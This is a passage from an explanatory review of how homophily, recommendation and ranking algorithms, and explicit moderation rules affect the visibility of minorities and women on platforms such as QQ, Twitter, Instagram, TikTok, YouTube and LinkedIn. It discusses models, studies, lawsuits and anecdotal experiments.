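For QQ, Zhang and colleagues measured some parameters directly and chose the other five to fit the data. The fitted model reproduced the rise and fall in the share of female-dominated groups, with the peak at the right size. It also reproduced a rise and fall in the average share of women, but put the peak in the wrong place.

The WhatsApp fit was less successful. When the researchers used the rate of new groups measured from the data, the share of groups opposed to the BJP fell steadily in the model, and the chasm disappeared. It returned when they fitted that rate as another parameter. They did so because members of the sampled groups probably belonged to other groups outside the sample, which would distort the measured rate. But the model needed this extra freedom to produce the chasm, so it offers little independent support for the pattern.

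The parameters were also chosen only so that the ratio of minority to majority groups, added up over all sizes, came close to the observed total. Many different curves have the same total, and many combinations of the five parameters can produce it, so the fitted acceptance probabilities are poor evidence of what people on QQ or WhatsApp prefer.

The model also conflicts with the QQ data in a more basic way. Its groups keep growing, so older groups are larger on average. In their study of QQ groups, You and colleagues found that average size hardly depended on when a group was founded, even when they left out groups close to the size limits. They suggest that most people who want to join do so soon after a group starts, when the news spreads among the founder's contacts, and that later arrivals and departures roughly cancel out. If that is right, the founder's social circle may matter more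 than years of rich-get-richer growth. Joining a QQ group also requires the administrator's approval, so who joins depends on the administrator as well as the applicant.

The model's power laws may not fit WhatsApp in general either. *Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data*, a study of a representative sample of the Dutch population, found that the number of WhatsApp connections varies widely from person to person but does not follow a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve, fitted best.

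Distributions of this kind can produce a chasm without any particular growth mechanism. Suppose a minority has 30 percent of all groups, and group sizes are log-normal with a median of 20 for both the minority and the majority. If the standard deviation of log size is 0.8 for the minority and 1 for the majority, the minority has about 35 percent of groups with 20 members, but only about 21 percent of those with 4 and of those with 100. Anything that makes the majority's group sizes vary more than the minority's could have this effect, so a rise and fall in the minority's share is, on its own, weak evidence for selective homophily.

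Observing how people find groups would provide better evidence. If selective homophily occurs, people should favor their own side more when they find a group through its popularity than when they come across one by chance. The QQ and WhatsApp data show who belongs to which group, but not how they found it.

### Instagram and Twitter

No one seems to have directly replicated the chat-group result. Shen and colleagues, for example, cite it but do not test it on new data. Some evidence from other networks is consistent with it.

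Zhang and colleagues also examined 553,628 Instagram users, 54.4 percent of them women. As users' number of connections increased, the share of women among those *connections* rose and then fell. This differs from the share of women among users at each level of popularity. A popular man whose contacts are mostly women would raise the first share but lower the second. A version of their model for networks of people, with both channels, reproduced the rise and fall, including the turning point.

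The researchers found a similar curve when they turned the QQ data into a network of people by linking everyone who shared a group. This adds little independent evidence because the new network largely repeats the pattern by group size. For example, someone whose only group has 50 members automatically has 49 connections.

Earlier work on Twitter provides more independent evidence. In *Twitter's Glass Ceiling*, Nilizadeh, Groggel and colleagues (2016) studied a random sample of 94,645 accounts from 2015 and inferred perceived gender from names and profile pictures. The median user perceived as female had 200 followers, compared with 163 for users perceived as male, but men were better represented among the most followed accounts. Women must therefore have been more common in the upper half than in the lower half, but less common near the top. This fits the chasm pattern, although the study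 did not measure the share of women at each level.

The researchers also divided users into quarters by number of followers and allowed for differences such as account age, number of tweets and the topics people were known for. In the lowest quarter, men had 7 percent fewer followers than comparable women, and in the next two quarters they had 1 to 2 percent fewer. In the top quarter, men had 2.24 times as many. A few celebrities may have strongly influenced this last figure, since the largest account in the full sample had more than 42 million followers.

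The gap in retweets was smaller, with men in the top quarter receiving 16 percent more than women. But at every level, women appeared on more lists, which users create to group accounts by topic. The study was observational, and Nilizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people who were already famous may have brought an existing gender gap with them to Twitter.

A larger study leaves the lower range unclear. In *White, Man, and Highly Followed*, Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto (2017) inferred gender from the profile pictures of 1.67 million users who were probably in the United States. Women made up 52.7 percent of the sample but only 42.7 percent of the most followed 1 percent. They became the majority once the count included the top 14 percent. As in the worked example, counting from the top down can hide a chasm. A chasm would be certain only if women's share rose above 52.7 percent at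 some cut-off, because their share of the accounts below it would then have to be less than 52.7 percent.

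## What do recommendation and ranking algorithms add?

Algorithms that suggest whom to follow tend to help popular accounts most, so they can widen a gap between two groups without using any information about who belongs to which. The effects of ranking algorithms vary more. PageRank mostly reproduces or reduces the inequality in follower counts, while another method, HITS, increases it when homophily is strong.

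The best evidence from a live platform is about popular and unpopular accounts, not social groups. The evidence on groups comes mainly from simulations, some of which start from real networks.

### Twitter's follow suggestions

On July 30, 2010, Twitter launched "Who to Follow", a box on its main page that suggested accounts, usually three at a time. All users had it within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) treated the launch as a natural experiment and compared the four weeks before it with the four weeks after. New follows rose about 22 percent, from an average of 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions probably caused most of the increase.

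Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, by roughly 15 percent for those with fewer than 10,000 followers and about 50 percent for those with 100,000 or more.

This was not because Twitter suggested the biggest accounts out of all proportion. Many suggestions were friends of friends, meaning accounts followed by the accounts that a user already follows. Su and colleagues modeled this as a random walk of two steps, from the user to a random account they follow, and from there to a random account which that one follows. In a network with a given number of links per person but otherwise random, every step leads to an account with a probability equal to its share of all links. The walk therefore suggests account j with probability

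d(j)/E × (1 − ε),

where d(j) is the account's number of followers, E is the number of links in the network, and ε is a correction that is negligible in a large network. An account with 10,000 followers in a network of 10 million links would get about 0.1 percent of the suggestions.

If people acted on all suggestions at the same rate, this rule would add the same percentage to every account's followers each day. But large accounts had been growing more slowly in percentage terms, so the same addition meant more to them. Su and colleagues use 0.05 percent a day as an example, which gives the following results with the growth rates they measured:

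| Followers | Daily growth before the launch | Daily growth with 0.05 points more | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.35% | 17% |
| More than 1 million | 0.10% | 0.15% | 50% |

These gains are close to the ones that Su and colleagues observed, although the 0.05 is only illustrative. They also proved that, in general, if an account's natural growth rises less than proportionally with its size, and suggestions rise in proportion to size, the relative gain from suggestions increases with size.

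Large accounts' natural growth may be slow partly because their followers have many of the same followers. Accounts with 1,000 followers typically had a million followers of followers, or 1,000 per follower. Accounts with a million followers had only 10 per follower.

Suggestions of the most popular accounts also led to an immediate follow more than three times as often as the average suggestion. This figure comes from October 6–12, 2015, because the records from 2010 no longer existed. By 2015, Twitter was showing the largest accounts somewhat less often per follower than smaller ones, probably to make its suggestions more diverse.

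After the launch, the largest accounts still had the lowest percentage growth, so they were still growing less than proportionally to their size. But the suggestions brought Twitter closer to the strict proportionality of Barabási and Albert's rule, under which the largest nodes can grow larger. The share of new follows going to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75 percent before the launch to 71 percent afterwards.

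The suggestions also changed the network's structure. The share of new links that connected two people who already shared a connection rose from 72 to 75 percent. The share that people eventually reciprocated fell from 38 to 36 percent, since celebrities rarely follow their fans back.

Su and colleagues caution that they measured a short-term effect, and that some people would have found the same accounts later without help. Without personal suggestions, users might also have turned to published lists of accounts to follow, which could have favored celebrities even more. But Su and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Daly and colleagues gave groups of about 600 users of SocialBlue, a social network at IBM, suggestions from four algorithms, and the friend-of-friend algorithm helped popular users disproportionately.

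Neither study compared social groups, but the effect on groups whose members differ in popularity is easy to estimate. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 followers a day without recommendations. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers receive 600 of these in the first group and 400 in the second, and smaller accounts receive the rest. If recommendations increase these gains by 50 percent for the large accounts and 15 percent for the smaller ones, the first group now gains 1,360 followers a day and the second 1,290. The second group's share of new followers falls from 50 to 48.7 percent. This loss is small, but it recurs every day and arises entirely because large accounts receive fewer of the second group's new followers.

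### Likes and comments on Instagram

Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau (2018) examined the effect on groups more directly, using data they collected from Instagram in 2014 and 2015, before the site suggested accounts to its users. Zhang and colleagues later used the same data, in which women are 54 percent of users. Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau (2024) report in *Fairness Rising from the Ranks* that the network has 652,931 links, each meaning that one user liked or commented on another's photo. The network does not include follower counts.

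Men and women both favored photos by their own sex, but men did so more. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to respond to men's photos as to women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to respond to women's photos as to men's. By the break-even formula for unequal homophily, this helps men, who are the minority here, because their extra preference multiplied by their share of users (0.2 × 0.456, or about 0.09) is larger than women's (0.1 × 0.544, or about 0.05). The Morning Paper's summary of the study, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks*, reports that the difference in preference remained after the researchers accounted for how much people posted. The researchers had no measure of photo quality.

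The researchers then calculated whom two common algorithms would recommend:

- The Adamic–Adar index scores a pair of users by their shared contacts, and gives more weight to contacts who have few links. Each shared contact adds 1/ln(d), where d is that contact's degree. A contact with 10 links adds 0.43, and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14.
- The random walk takes two steps from a user, as in the Twitter model.

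No Instagram user saw these recommendations. The network is real, but the recommendations are simulated, and Instagram's own algorithm may differ from both.

Martineau gives these results:

| Users counted | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 54% |
| At least 10 connections | 48% |
| At least 10 recommendations, Adamic–Adar | 36% |
| At least 10 recommendations, random walk | 30% |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, Adamic–Adar (at least 23) | 26% |
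| Top 0.1% by recommendations, random walk (at least 12) | 28% |

The table involves some interpretation. The 48 and 52 percent are almost certainly the shares of women and men among users with at least 10 connections, since they add up to 100. Martineau instead describes them as the fractions of all women and all men who had that many connections. That would mean about half of all users had 10 or more, which is impossible because the average in this network is only about 2.4. The figures for recommendations also make sense only as shares of women and men.

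The drop from 48 to 30 percent also overstates what the algorithm adds. A user needs about 320 connections to be in the top 0.1 percent by engagement, but only 12 recommendations to be in the top 0.1 percent under the random walk. Users with at least 10 recommendations are therefore a much more exclusive group than users with at least 10 connections, and women were already scarcer among more popular users. A fair comparison would use equally exclusive groups, such as the top 0.1 percent by connections and the top 0.1 percent by recommendations.

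Published sources disagree about women's share of the 0.1 percent of users with the most connections. Martineau puts it at 54 percent, and Mock (2018), in *How algorithms pick winners and losers*, an article based on an interview with Stoica, puts it at 52 percent. But Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, states that most users with many connections are men, although men are the minority, and Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, reports that women's representation gets steadily worse at higher levels of popularity. *Fairness Rising from the Ranks* also treats men as the group with the advantage in number of connections.

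The lead researcher's own accounts are more reliable than the two press figures, which are suspiciously close to women's share of the whole sample. It would also be odd for women's share to fall to 48 percent at 10 connections and then recover to 54 percent at the very top. Men were therefore probably over-represented among the most popular users before any recommendations, but how much the algorithms added to their lead is uncertain. The algorithms would have roughly halved women's share of the top group if it really had been 52 or 54 percent, but they added less if it was already well below half.

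### Why recommended links can widen the gap

The Instagram researchers explained the pattern with an extension of Avin and colleagues' growth model. The minority's share r and the acceptance probability ρ work as before, but The Morning Paper describes two ways in which a newcomer can find a contact:

- With probability ζ (zeta), the newcomer looks without help. It either picks an existing node at random, with probability η, or picks a random node and copies one of its links, which favors popular nodes.
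- Otherwise the newcomer follows a recommendation. It picks a random node and takes a random walk of two steps from there.

Stoica's slides differ in one detail, since there an existing member follows the recommendation instead of a newcomer.

The researchers proved that, for 0 < r < 1/2 and 0 < ρ < 1, both colors still follow power laws, and that recommendations push the two exponents further apart:

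β_rec(R) > β(R) > 3 > β(B) > β_rec(B).

Here β is the exponent without recommendations and β_rec the exponent with them. With recommendations, the red share therefore falls faster towards the top. The red share of all links is also lower.

The two steps of the walk help explain this. Take r = 0.3, ρ = 0.7 and η = 1/2, and suppose each person follows one account. Without recommendations, this is the example used for Avin and colleagues' model. In the long run, 35.4 percent of red people and 21.2 percent of blue people follow a red account, so red accounts receive 25.4 percent of all follows (0.3 × 35.4 + 0.7 × 21.2).

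A random walk that starts from a random person has a 25.4 percent chance of reaching a red account on its first step, although 30 percent of people are red. The second step is therefore more likely than the first to start from a blue person, and blue people mostly follow blue accounts. This lowers the chance of reaching a red account to 0.254 × 35.4 + 0.746 × 21.2, or 24.8 percent. People looking for contacts without help find red accounts more often, 27.7 percent of the time, because half of their picks ignore popularity.

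People then apply their own preferences to the walk's suggestions, which lowers the red share of recommended links to about 23 percent. This figure is almost the same whether the walk starts from the person who receives the recommendation or from someone else.

The loss compounds because later walks pass through the links that earlier ones created. If half of all links come from recommendations, the red share of follows settles at about 20 percent, compared with 25.4 percent without recommendations. This calculation explains the smaller red share of links but does not give the exponents, which also depend on how strongly recommendations favor popular accounts of either color.

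The walk has no information about color and only follows links that people have made, so homophily affects a red account twice, first when people choose their contacts and again when the algorithm searches the resulting links. Without homophily, those links would show no color preference for the walk to reproduce. Su and colleagues' proof that recommendations are proportional to followers applies to that case, because their random network contains no groups.

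If the minority is sufficiently more homophilic than the majority, the order of the exponents reverses, and recommendations increase the minority's advantage. Instagram fits this case of the theorem, with men as the favored minority. If men and women were equally homophilic, the model would have predicted an advantage for women.

In the Twitter data, people accept suggestions of famous accounts more readily, but the model leaves this out. If one group has few of the famous accounts, this tendency could widen the gap further.

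Other studies have simulated many rounds of recommendations. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated the feedback loop between users and a recommender. *Link recommendations* (2022) applied five algorithms repeatedly to simulated directed networks with different levels of homophily and minority sizes. The networks became more cohesive over time, which agrees with the rise in closed triangles on Twitter. Results from a single snapshot of a network may not last, but most research on fairness in this area has used only single snapshots, as Helic, Strohmaier and Kern (2024) point out.

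### How PageRank and HITS work

Recommendations add links to a network, while rankings order its existing nodes, for example in search results or lists of leading experts. Rankings make comparisons easier because the top 1 percent contains the same number of places under every method. The natural baseline is a ranking by degree. An algorithm adds to the gap if it puts fewer minority members near the top than a ranking by degree would.

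PageRank, on which Google built its search engine, imagines someone who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random node. A node's score is the share of time that this person spends there:

score(v) = (1 − η)/N + η × the sum of score(u)/out(u) over all nodes u that link to v.

N is the number of nodes, out(u) is the number of links that u makes, and η is now the probability of following a link instead of jumping, usually 0.85. A follower counts for more if their own score is high, and for less if they follow many others. Someone who follows 200 accounts gives each of them a two-hundredth of what they pass on.

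In an undirected network without random jumps, a node's PageRank score is exactly proportional to its degree. In the five-node network described earlier, node A has 3 of the 8 link ends, so it would get a score of 3/8. PageRank then adds nothing to the existing inequality in degree. It can differ from a ranking by degree only when there are directed links or random jumps.

HITS gives each node an authority score, which is high if good hubs link to it, and a hub score, which is high if it links to good authorities. The algorithm starts with every hub score at 1 and updates the two scores in turn. Each authority score becomes the sum of the hub scores of the nodes that link to it, and each hub score becomes the sum of the authority scores of the nodes it links to. Unlike PageRank, HITS does not divide a node's influence among the nodes it links to.

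Suppose five red people all follow the same red account and nobody else, and four blue people all follow the same two blue accounts.

| | Red account | Each blue account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 5 | 4 |
| PageRank, relative to an account without followers | 5.25 | 2.7 |
| HITS authority after one round | 5 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 25 | 32 |
| After three rounds | 125 | 256 |

The red account has the most followers. PageRank puts it further ahead, because its followers do not divide their influence. HITS puts it behind from the second round on, because the two blue accounts share their followers and so raise each other's scores. Each round multiplies the red score by five and the blue scores by eight, so after ten rounds the red account has less than 2 percent of either blue account's authority.

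Computer scientists call this the tightly knit community effect. Earlier work associated it with groups that have no links between them, but Stoica and colleagues found that partial homophily is enough to produce it.

### When does a ranking reduce, copy or raise a minority's share?

Stoica and colleagues showed that, in networks grown by Avin and colleagues' rules, a node's HITS authority score is approximately its number of followers multiplied by a factor that depends only on its color. The factor is smaller for red nodes, so a red node ranks below a blue node with the same number of followers. This difference grows with homophily. Without homophily, the factors are equal, and HITS treats both colors the same way a ranking by degree does. The result relies on a mean-field approximation, which replaces random quantities with their averages.

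This is because HITS goes backward from an account to its followers and then forward to the other accounts they follow. In a homophilic network, the followers of a popular blue account tend to follow other popular blue accounts, so these accounts keep adding to one another's authority. PageRank only moves forward, and its random jumps weaken the influence of long chains of links.

Stoica and colleagues also simulated networks of 1,000 nodes in which each node makes six links and 30 percent of nodes are red. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs:

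- With strong homophily (ρ = 0.1), red nodes made up less than 20 percent of the top 10 percent under HITS, and of every smaller top group. The rankings by degree and by PageRank were more even.
- With weaker homophily (ρ = 0.3 and 0.5), HITS and degree gave similar rankings, and in both the red share dwindled towards the top.
- PageRank stayed close to the ranking by degree for most of its length, but included more red nodes among the very highest.

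As the groups become more segregated, the minority therefore recovers its share of popular nodes, as in the growth models described earlier, but its position under HITS gets worse.

The improvement under PageRank at the very top agrees with a proof by Antunes and colleagues (2023), which Stoica and colleagues cite. The proof shows that the top nodes' PageRank scores follow a power law with the same exponent in both groups, even where the exponents for degree differ. Equal exponents stop the minority's share of the top nodes from falling towards zero, but they do not guarantee that it matches the minority's share of the population. Few people would benefit in a network of 1,000 nodes, because the top 1 percent is only 10 nodes.

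Espín-Noboa and colleagues reached a conclusion about PageRank that sounds less favorable. In their simulations of PageRank and Twitter's Who-to-Follow algorithm, what mattered was the majority's preference:

| The majority's preference | Minority's share of the top ranks, compared with its share of the population |
|---|---|
| For its own group | Lower |
| None | About the same |
| For the minority | Higher |

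A summary by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, concludes that such algorithms can distort the visibility of minorities in unexpected ways. But the table follows the same pattern as Karimi and colleagues' results for degree, which involved no ranking algorithm. Espín-Noboa and colleagues compared the rankings with the minority's share of the population, whereas Stoica and colleagues compared them with a ranking by degree. A minority can therefore be scarce at the top of a PageRank ranking relative to its share of the population, even if it is no scarcer there than in a ranking by degree.

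Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that a minority can still improve its position when the majority is homophilic, by making more links or by favoring its own members more.

### Rankings of three real networks

Stoica and colleagues tested the algorithms on citations between physics papers, citations between computer scientists, and the Instagram data from 2014 and 2015. The rankings are simulated, meaning the researchers computed them afterwards and no website displayed them. They measured homophily by dividing the number of mixed links by the number expected by chance, so a lower figure means stronger homophily.

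| | Physics papers | Computer scientists | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,281 | 1,224,996 | 553,628 |
| Minority | Classical statistical mechanics, 32% | Women, 22% | Men, 46% |
| Mixed links, relative to chance | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Group ahead by degree | Majority | Majority | Minority |
| Effect of HITS on its lead | Large increase | Slight increase | Moderate increase |
| Effect of PageRank on its lead | Decrease | Little change | Decrease |

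HITS increased the lead of whichever group was already ahead, most of all in the most homophilic network. This fits the theory, but there were only three networks, and they differ in many ways besides homophily. On Instagram, HITS again favored men, although women were the larger group.

PageRank fitted the theory less well. In the simulations, it helped the minority only at the very top. In the physics and Instagram data, it brought each group's share of most of the ranking closer to its share of the population, but some bias remained at the very top. Among computer scientists, it reproduced the ranking by degree.

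Stoica and colleagues suspect that the number of links people make is responsible. Everyone makes six in the simulations, but in real networks some people make many more than others, and PageRank divides each person's influence by that number. PageRank will therefore rank women lower than their follower counts suggest if their followers typically follow more accounts than men's followers do, and higher if they follow fewer. The growth models that give every newcomer the same number of links leave out this effect.

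The Instagram figure for mixed links is hard to reconcile with the preferences reported in 2018, although both describe the same collection of data. By chance, 49.6 percent of links would join a man and a woman, so a ratio of 0.44 means only about 22 percent do. But if men are 1.2 times as likely to respond to men as to women, and women 1.1 times as likely to respond to women as to men, about 46 percent of links should be mixed. These percentages imply very different levels of homophily. Either level would give men an advantage if men are the more homophilic group, but how much HITS adds also depends on the strength of homophily. The Instagram results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

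Evidence from rankings on live platforms is harder to connect to these mechanisms. Stoica and colleagues cite Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), who found that a Google image search for the gender-neutral word "person" returned a disproportionate number of men, and that the imbalance varied with the level of gender inequality in the country where they ran the search. But image search uses many signals besides links, so the result does not show whether homophily and rich-get-richer growth produced the imbalance or whether the images available online already contained it.

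## How does this differ from explicit discrimination?

Explicit discrimination means treating people differently because of their group. Systemic effects come from many separate choices and from the way a network grows, even if no rule depends on group membership. Either can leave a group underrepresented among the most visible accounts, so the size of a gap does not show its cause.

### Four sources of a visibility gap

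US lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, which is treating people differently because of their group, from *disparate impact*, which is a neutral rule whose results differ by group. A platform that limits the reach of disabled users' videos is practicing disparate treatment. A platform that favors posts by senior managers applies the same rule to everyone, but that rule has a disparate impact on women if fewer women than men are senior managers.

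| Source of the gap | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that names a group | Moderators hide videos of disabled people | Disparate treatment |
| A learned signal that stands in for a group | An algorithm favors a writing style more common among men | Usually disparate impact |
| The audience's preferences | Men respond more to men's photos | Neither, until the platform's ranking builds on them |
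| Advantages from earlier growth | A feed favors authors it has shown before | Disparate impact |

Whether using a learned signal counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact depends on why the platform uses it. If a company deliberately uses first names to push women down the feed, that is disparate treatment, even if its code never mentions gender. If an algorithm favors a certain style only because it attracted clicks in the past, any resulting disparity between groups is disparate impact.

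*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) describes a neutral rule that produces unequal results. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, has a reputation system that rewards answering questions more than asking them. Women there are more likely to ask and men are more likely to answer, so men benefit more.

An explicit rule can also leave a disadvantage that outlasts it. In Barabási and Albert's model, an account's number of links grows with the square root of the network's age. Suppose a platform stops a few accounts from gaining followers while the network quadruples in size. Comparable accounts double their followers in that time. When the platform lifts the restriction, all these accounts grow at the same percentage rate, so the restricted ones continue to have half as many followers as the others. Checking the platform's current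 rules would not reveal the cause.

### TikTok's rules on disability and appearance

TikTok once had explicit rules of this kind. In December 2019, Köver and Reuter reported in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* that leaked guidelines told the company's moderators to limit the reach of videos of people they considered vulnerable to bullying. The guidelines gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether a person fitted the description.

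They marked such videos as "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country of upload. For a video uploaded in Germany, this cut the possible audience from a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok went further with users it considered especially vulnerable. Their videos got an automatic tag when they reached moderators, after 6,000 to 10,000 views, and dropped out of the main recommendation feed once they passed a certain number of views. A list of 24 such accounts included fat users and many people who displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

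In 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* revealed another document, in which TikTok told moderators to keep videos out of the recommendation feed if they showed "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles", slums or a crack in the wall of someone's home. The stated reason was that such videos could put off new users.

TikTok told Köver and Reuter that the rules were an early response to bullying, meant to be temporary, and that it had replaced them. It gave The Intercept a similar explanation and said the rules were already out of use. But the document on appearance doesn't mention bullying. The disability rules still applied in September 2019, according to Köver and Reuter's documents, and The Intercept's sources said the other rules were in use until at least late 2019.

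TikTok's rules on disability were disparate treatment whether or not the company meant well. They could also produce what looks like a glass ceiling, because the restricted users would keep their normal share of videos with a few thousand views and almost disappear above that. Homophily and rich-get-richer growth lower a group's share gradually as view counts rise, whereas a fixed cap should make it drop abruptly, so an abrupt drop is a good reason to look for a hidden rule.

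### The lawsuits against YouTube

Explicit discrimination is much harder to prove without leaked documents. LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in 2019 (*Divino*), and Black and Hispanic creators did the same in 2020 (*Newman*). Both groups accused YouTube of restricting their videos, or stopping them from earning money, because of who they were. In the summer of 2023, a federal court in California dismissed both cases "with prejudice", so the creators could appeal but could not file the same claims again.

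The creators in *Newman* first relied partly on Section 1981, a federal law against racial discrimination in contracts. Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators’ Race-Based Discrimination Suit* reports that the court rejected this claim in 2021 because the creators had not given facts showing that YouTube discriminated "intentionally and purposefully". The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected it again in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Third Amended Complaint* (2022), along with a claim under the Unruh Act, California's main civil rights law for businesses. Claims based on the US Constitution failed because YouTube is not part of the government.

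That left mainly a claim for breach of contract. In 2021, YouTube had added a promise to apply its guidelines equally, regardless of a creator's background. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023), this promise could be binding, and it was plausible in general that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race. But the creators had to give facts suggesting that it had discriminated against them.

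Their main evidence was a chart that compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos by users they described as white. The judge found several problems with it:

- The sample was very small, and 26 of the 58 videos came from large corporations, which the creators had simply counted as white.
- Many of the paired videos differed in content. One restricted makeup tutorial, for example, joked about the Ku Klux Klan, while the tutorials in the comparison did not.
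- A few pairs, including some boxing videos, had no obvious difference, but the creators did not show how YouTube treated the same users' other videos.
- Some of the restrictions were older than the promise.

The missing context matters because a platform as large as YouTube makes many mistakes. Suppose it checks 100,000 harmless videos from each of two groups and wrongly restricts 1 percent of both. Each group then has 1,000 wrongly restricted videos, and either could fill a chart with 32 of them. To show unequal treatment, researchers would have to compare error rates in samples chosen without regard to whether the videos were restricted.

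*Divino* failed for different reasons. Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube* reports that Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from many lawsuits over users' content, blocked the claims under California's discrimination and unfair business practice laws. The legal blogger Goldman (2023) explains in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that the last remaining claim also relied on a promise of equal treatment that YouTube added two years after the creators sued.

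The court dismissed both cases because the complaints were inadequate, before any trial could test the evidence. The rulings therefore did not establish that YouTube treated all groups equally. Outsiders would struggle to write a better complaint because the platform holds most of the data they would need.

### The LinkedIn experiments

The dispute over visibility in LinkedIn's feed in late 2025 began when two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to publish the same post at the same time as they did. Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* that the women had more than 154,000 followers combined and the men about 9,400, but the men got much higher reach. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, while each man's got several thousand impressions.

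Other women then changed their own profiles. These are some of the results that Telford, Rosseinsky and Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, describe:

| User | What she changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and the style of her posts | Four to five times as many impressions |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% |
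| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender setting, name and photo | Higher reach |
| Cass Cooper, who is Black | Presented herself as a man | Lower reach |

Cornish had asked ChatGPT to make her text sound more masculine, so her result could reflect her new wording instead of her gender setting. Telford also found men and women who switched the setting and saw no meaningful change.

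Social Media Today quotes Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, as saying that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to determine the visibility of posts. LinkedIn examined some of the reported cases and found that gender did not influence distribution. According to Hinchliffe, the signals it does use include a person's position, industry, network and activity.

### Why the anecdotes are weak evidence

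A post's success varies greatly by chance, and early reactions can amplify small differences. Suppose 1,000 women change their gender setting and the change has no effect, but one in twenty happens to get at least twice her usual reach that week. Fifty women would have a striking result to write about, and the others would have less reason to post about theirs.

Many of the women took part because their reach had recently fallen. If the fall was partly bad luck, some recovery was likely whatever they did. A new name or photo can also change how readers respond, even if the algorithm ignores both. This second explanation does not apply to women who changed only the setting, provided readers couldn't see it, but their tests still had no control group.

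Gallop and Evans avoided some of these problems by using the same text at the same time, but the four authors differed in more than gender. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, show how much such differences can matter. They studied Bluesky's custom feeds, which anyone can create and which rank posts by their own rules. Between February and April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes. In 250 of these feeds, they found cases where different authors had posted identical text within two hours, and they grouped these posts into 64,853 matched sets.

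In a third of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 while another was missing. Wang and Singhal scored each copy as 1 divided by its rank, or 0 if it did not appear. Authors the feed had not shown before scored 0.061 lower for the same text, about the difference between 8th and 16th place. When they were compared with authors the feed had shown before, their copies ranked higher only 16 percent of the time. Even when they had more followers than the other author, they lost 74 percent of these comparisons.

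The study did not measure gender, and it cannot prove that past exposure caused the difference. For example, some feeds may accept only posts from a fixed list of authors. But the study shows that identical posts can have very different reach for reasons unrelated to their text, and that having more followers does not guarantee a better position.

### Why LinkedIn's statement is not enough

An algorithm can disadvantage women without any data on gender. Suppose 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women on a site have senior jobs, and posts by senior people get three times as many views as posts by junior people. Men's posts average 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.6 times the views of a junior person's post, and women's average 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4 times. Women get 12.5 percent fewer views per post, although men and women in comparable jobs get the same number. A woman who changes her gender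 setting gets no more views because her job stays the same.

LinkedIn has acknowledged this kind of problem. In Fortune's *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (2020), Saint-Jacques of LinkedIn says that treating people the same may not make outcomes equal. The company had begun to test even apparently neutral changes, such as a new background color, and found that some of them affected groups differently. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) also distinguishes equal treatment from equitable products. The statement that gender is not a signal is about equal treatment.

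The company also says it checks whether its systems rank any group systematically lower, which is closer to the right question. But it gave no figures for men's and women's reach in its replies to the press. Another of its checks looks at whether women see more irrelevant posts than men, which concerns women as readers, not as authors.

Recent changes to LinkedIn's feed make learned signals more important. Telford reports that by August 2025 LinkedIn had introduced large language models into the systems that classify and distribute posts. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026) describes the more detailed account LinkedIn published in March 2026. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), a LinkedIn representative said that users now see much more content from people outside their network, chosen by topic. This may reduce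 the direct effect of homophily in people's connections, but it gives the text of a post more influence. If men and women tend to write about different topics or in different styles, the text can act as a proxy for gender.

It is unclear how strongly language models favor one gender's writing. *Polarization by Default* (2026) tested models that selected posts from Twitter/X using only the text. They favored some political leanings so consistently that they reversed the balance of the original posts, in which right-leaning authors were the largest group. Gender had the weakest and least consistent effect. These results show that hiding the author's identity does not remove group bias, but they do not support the claim that such models strongly prefer men's posts.

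### Data from inside and outside the company

No controlled study of gender in LinkedIn's feed seems to have been published. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) examined gender and race in a different system, LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. As outsiders, the researchers had to collect search results and infer each person's gender and race, so wrong inferences could distort their findings.

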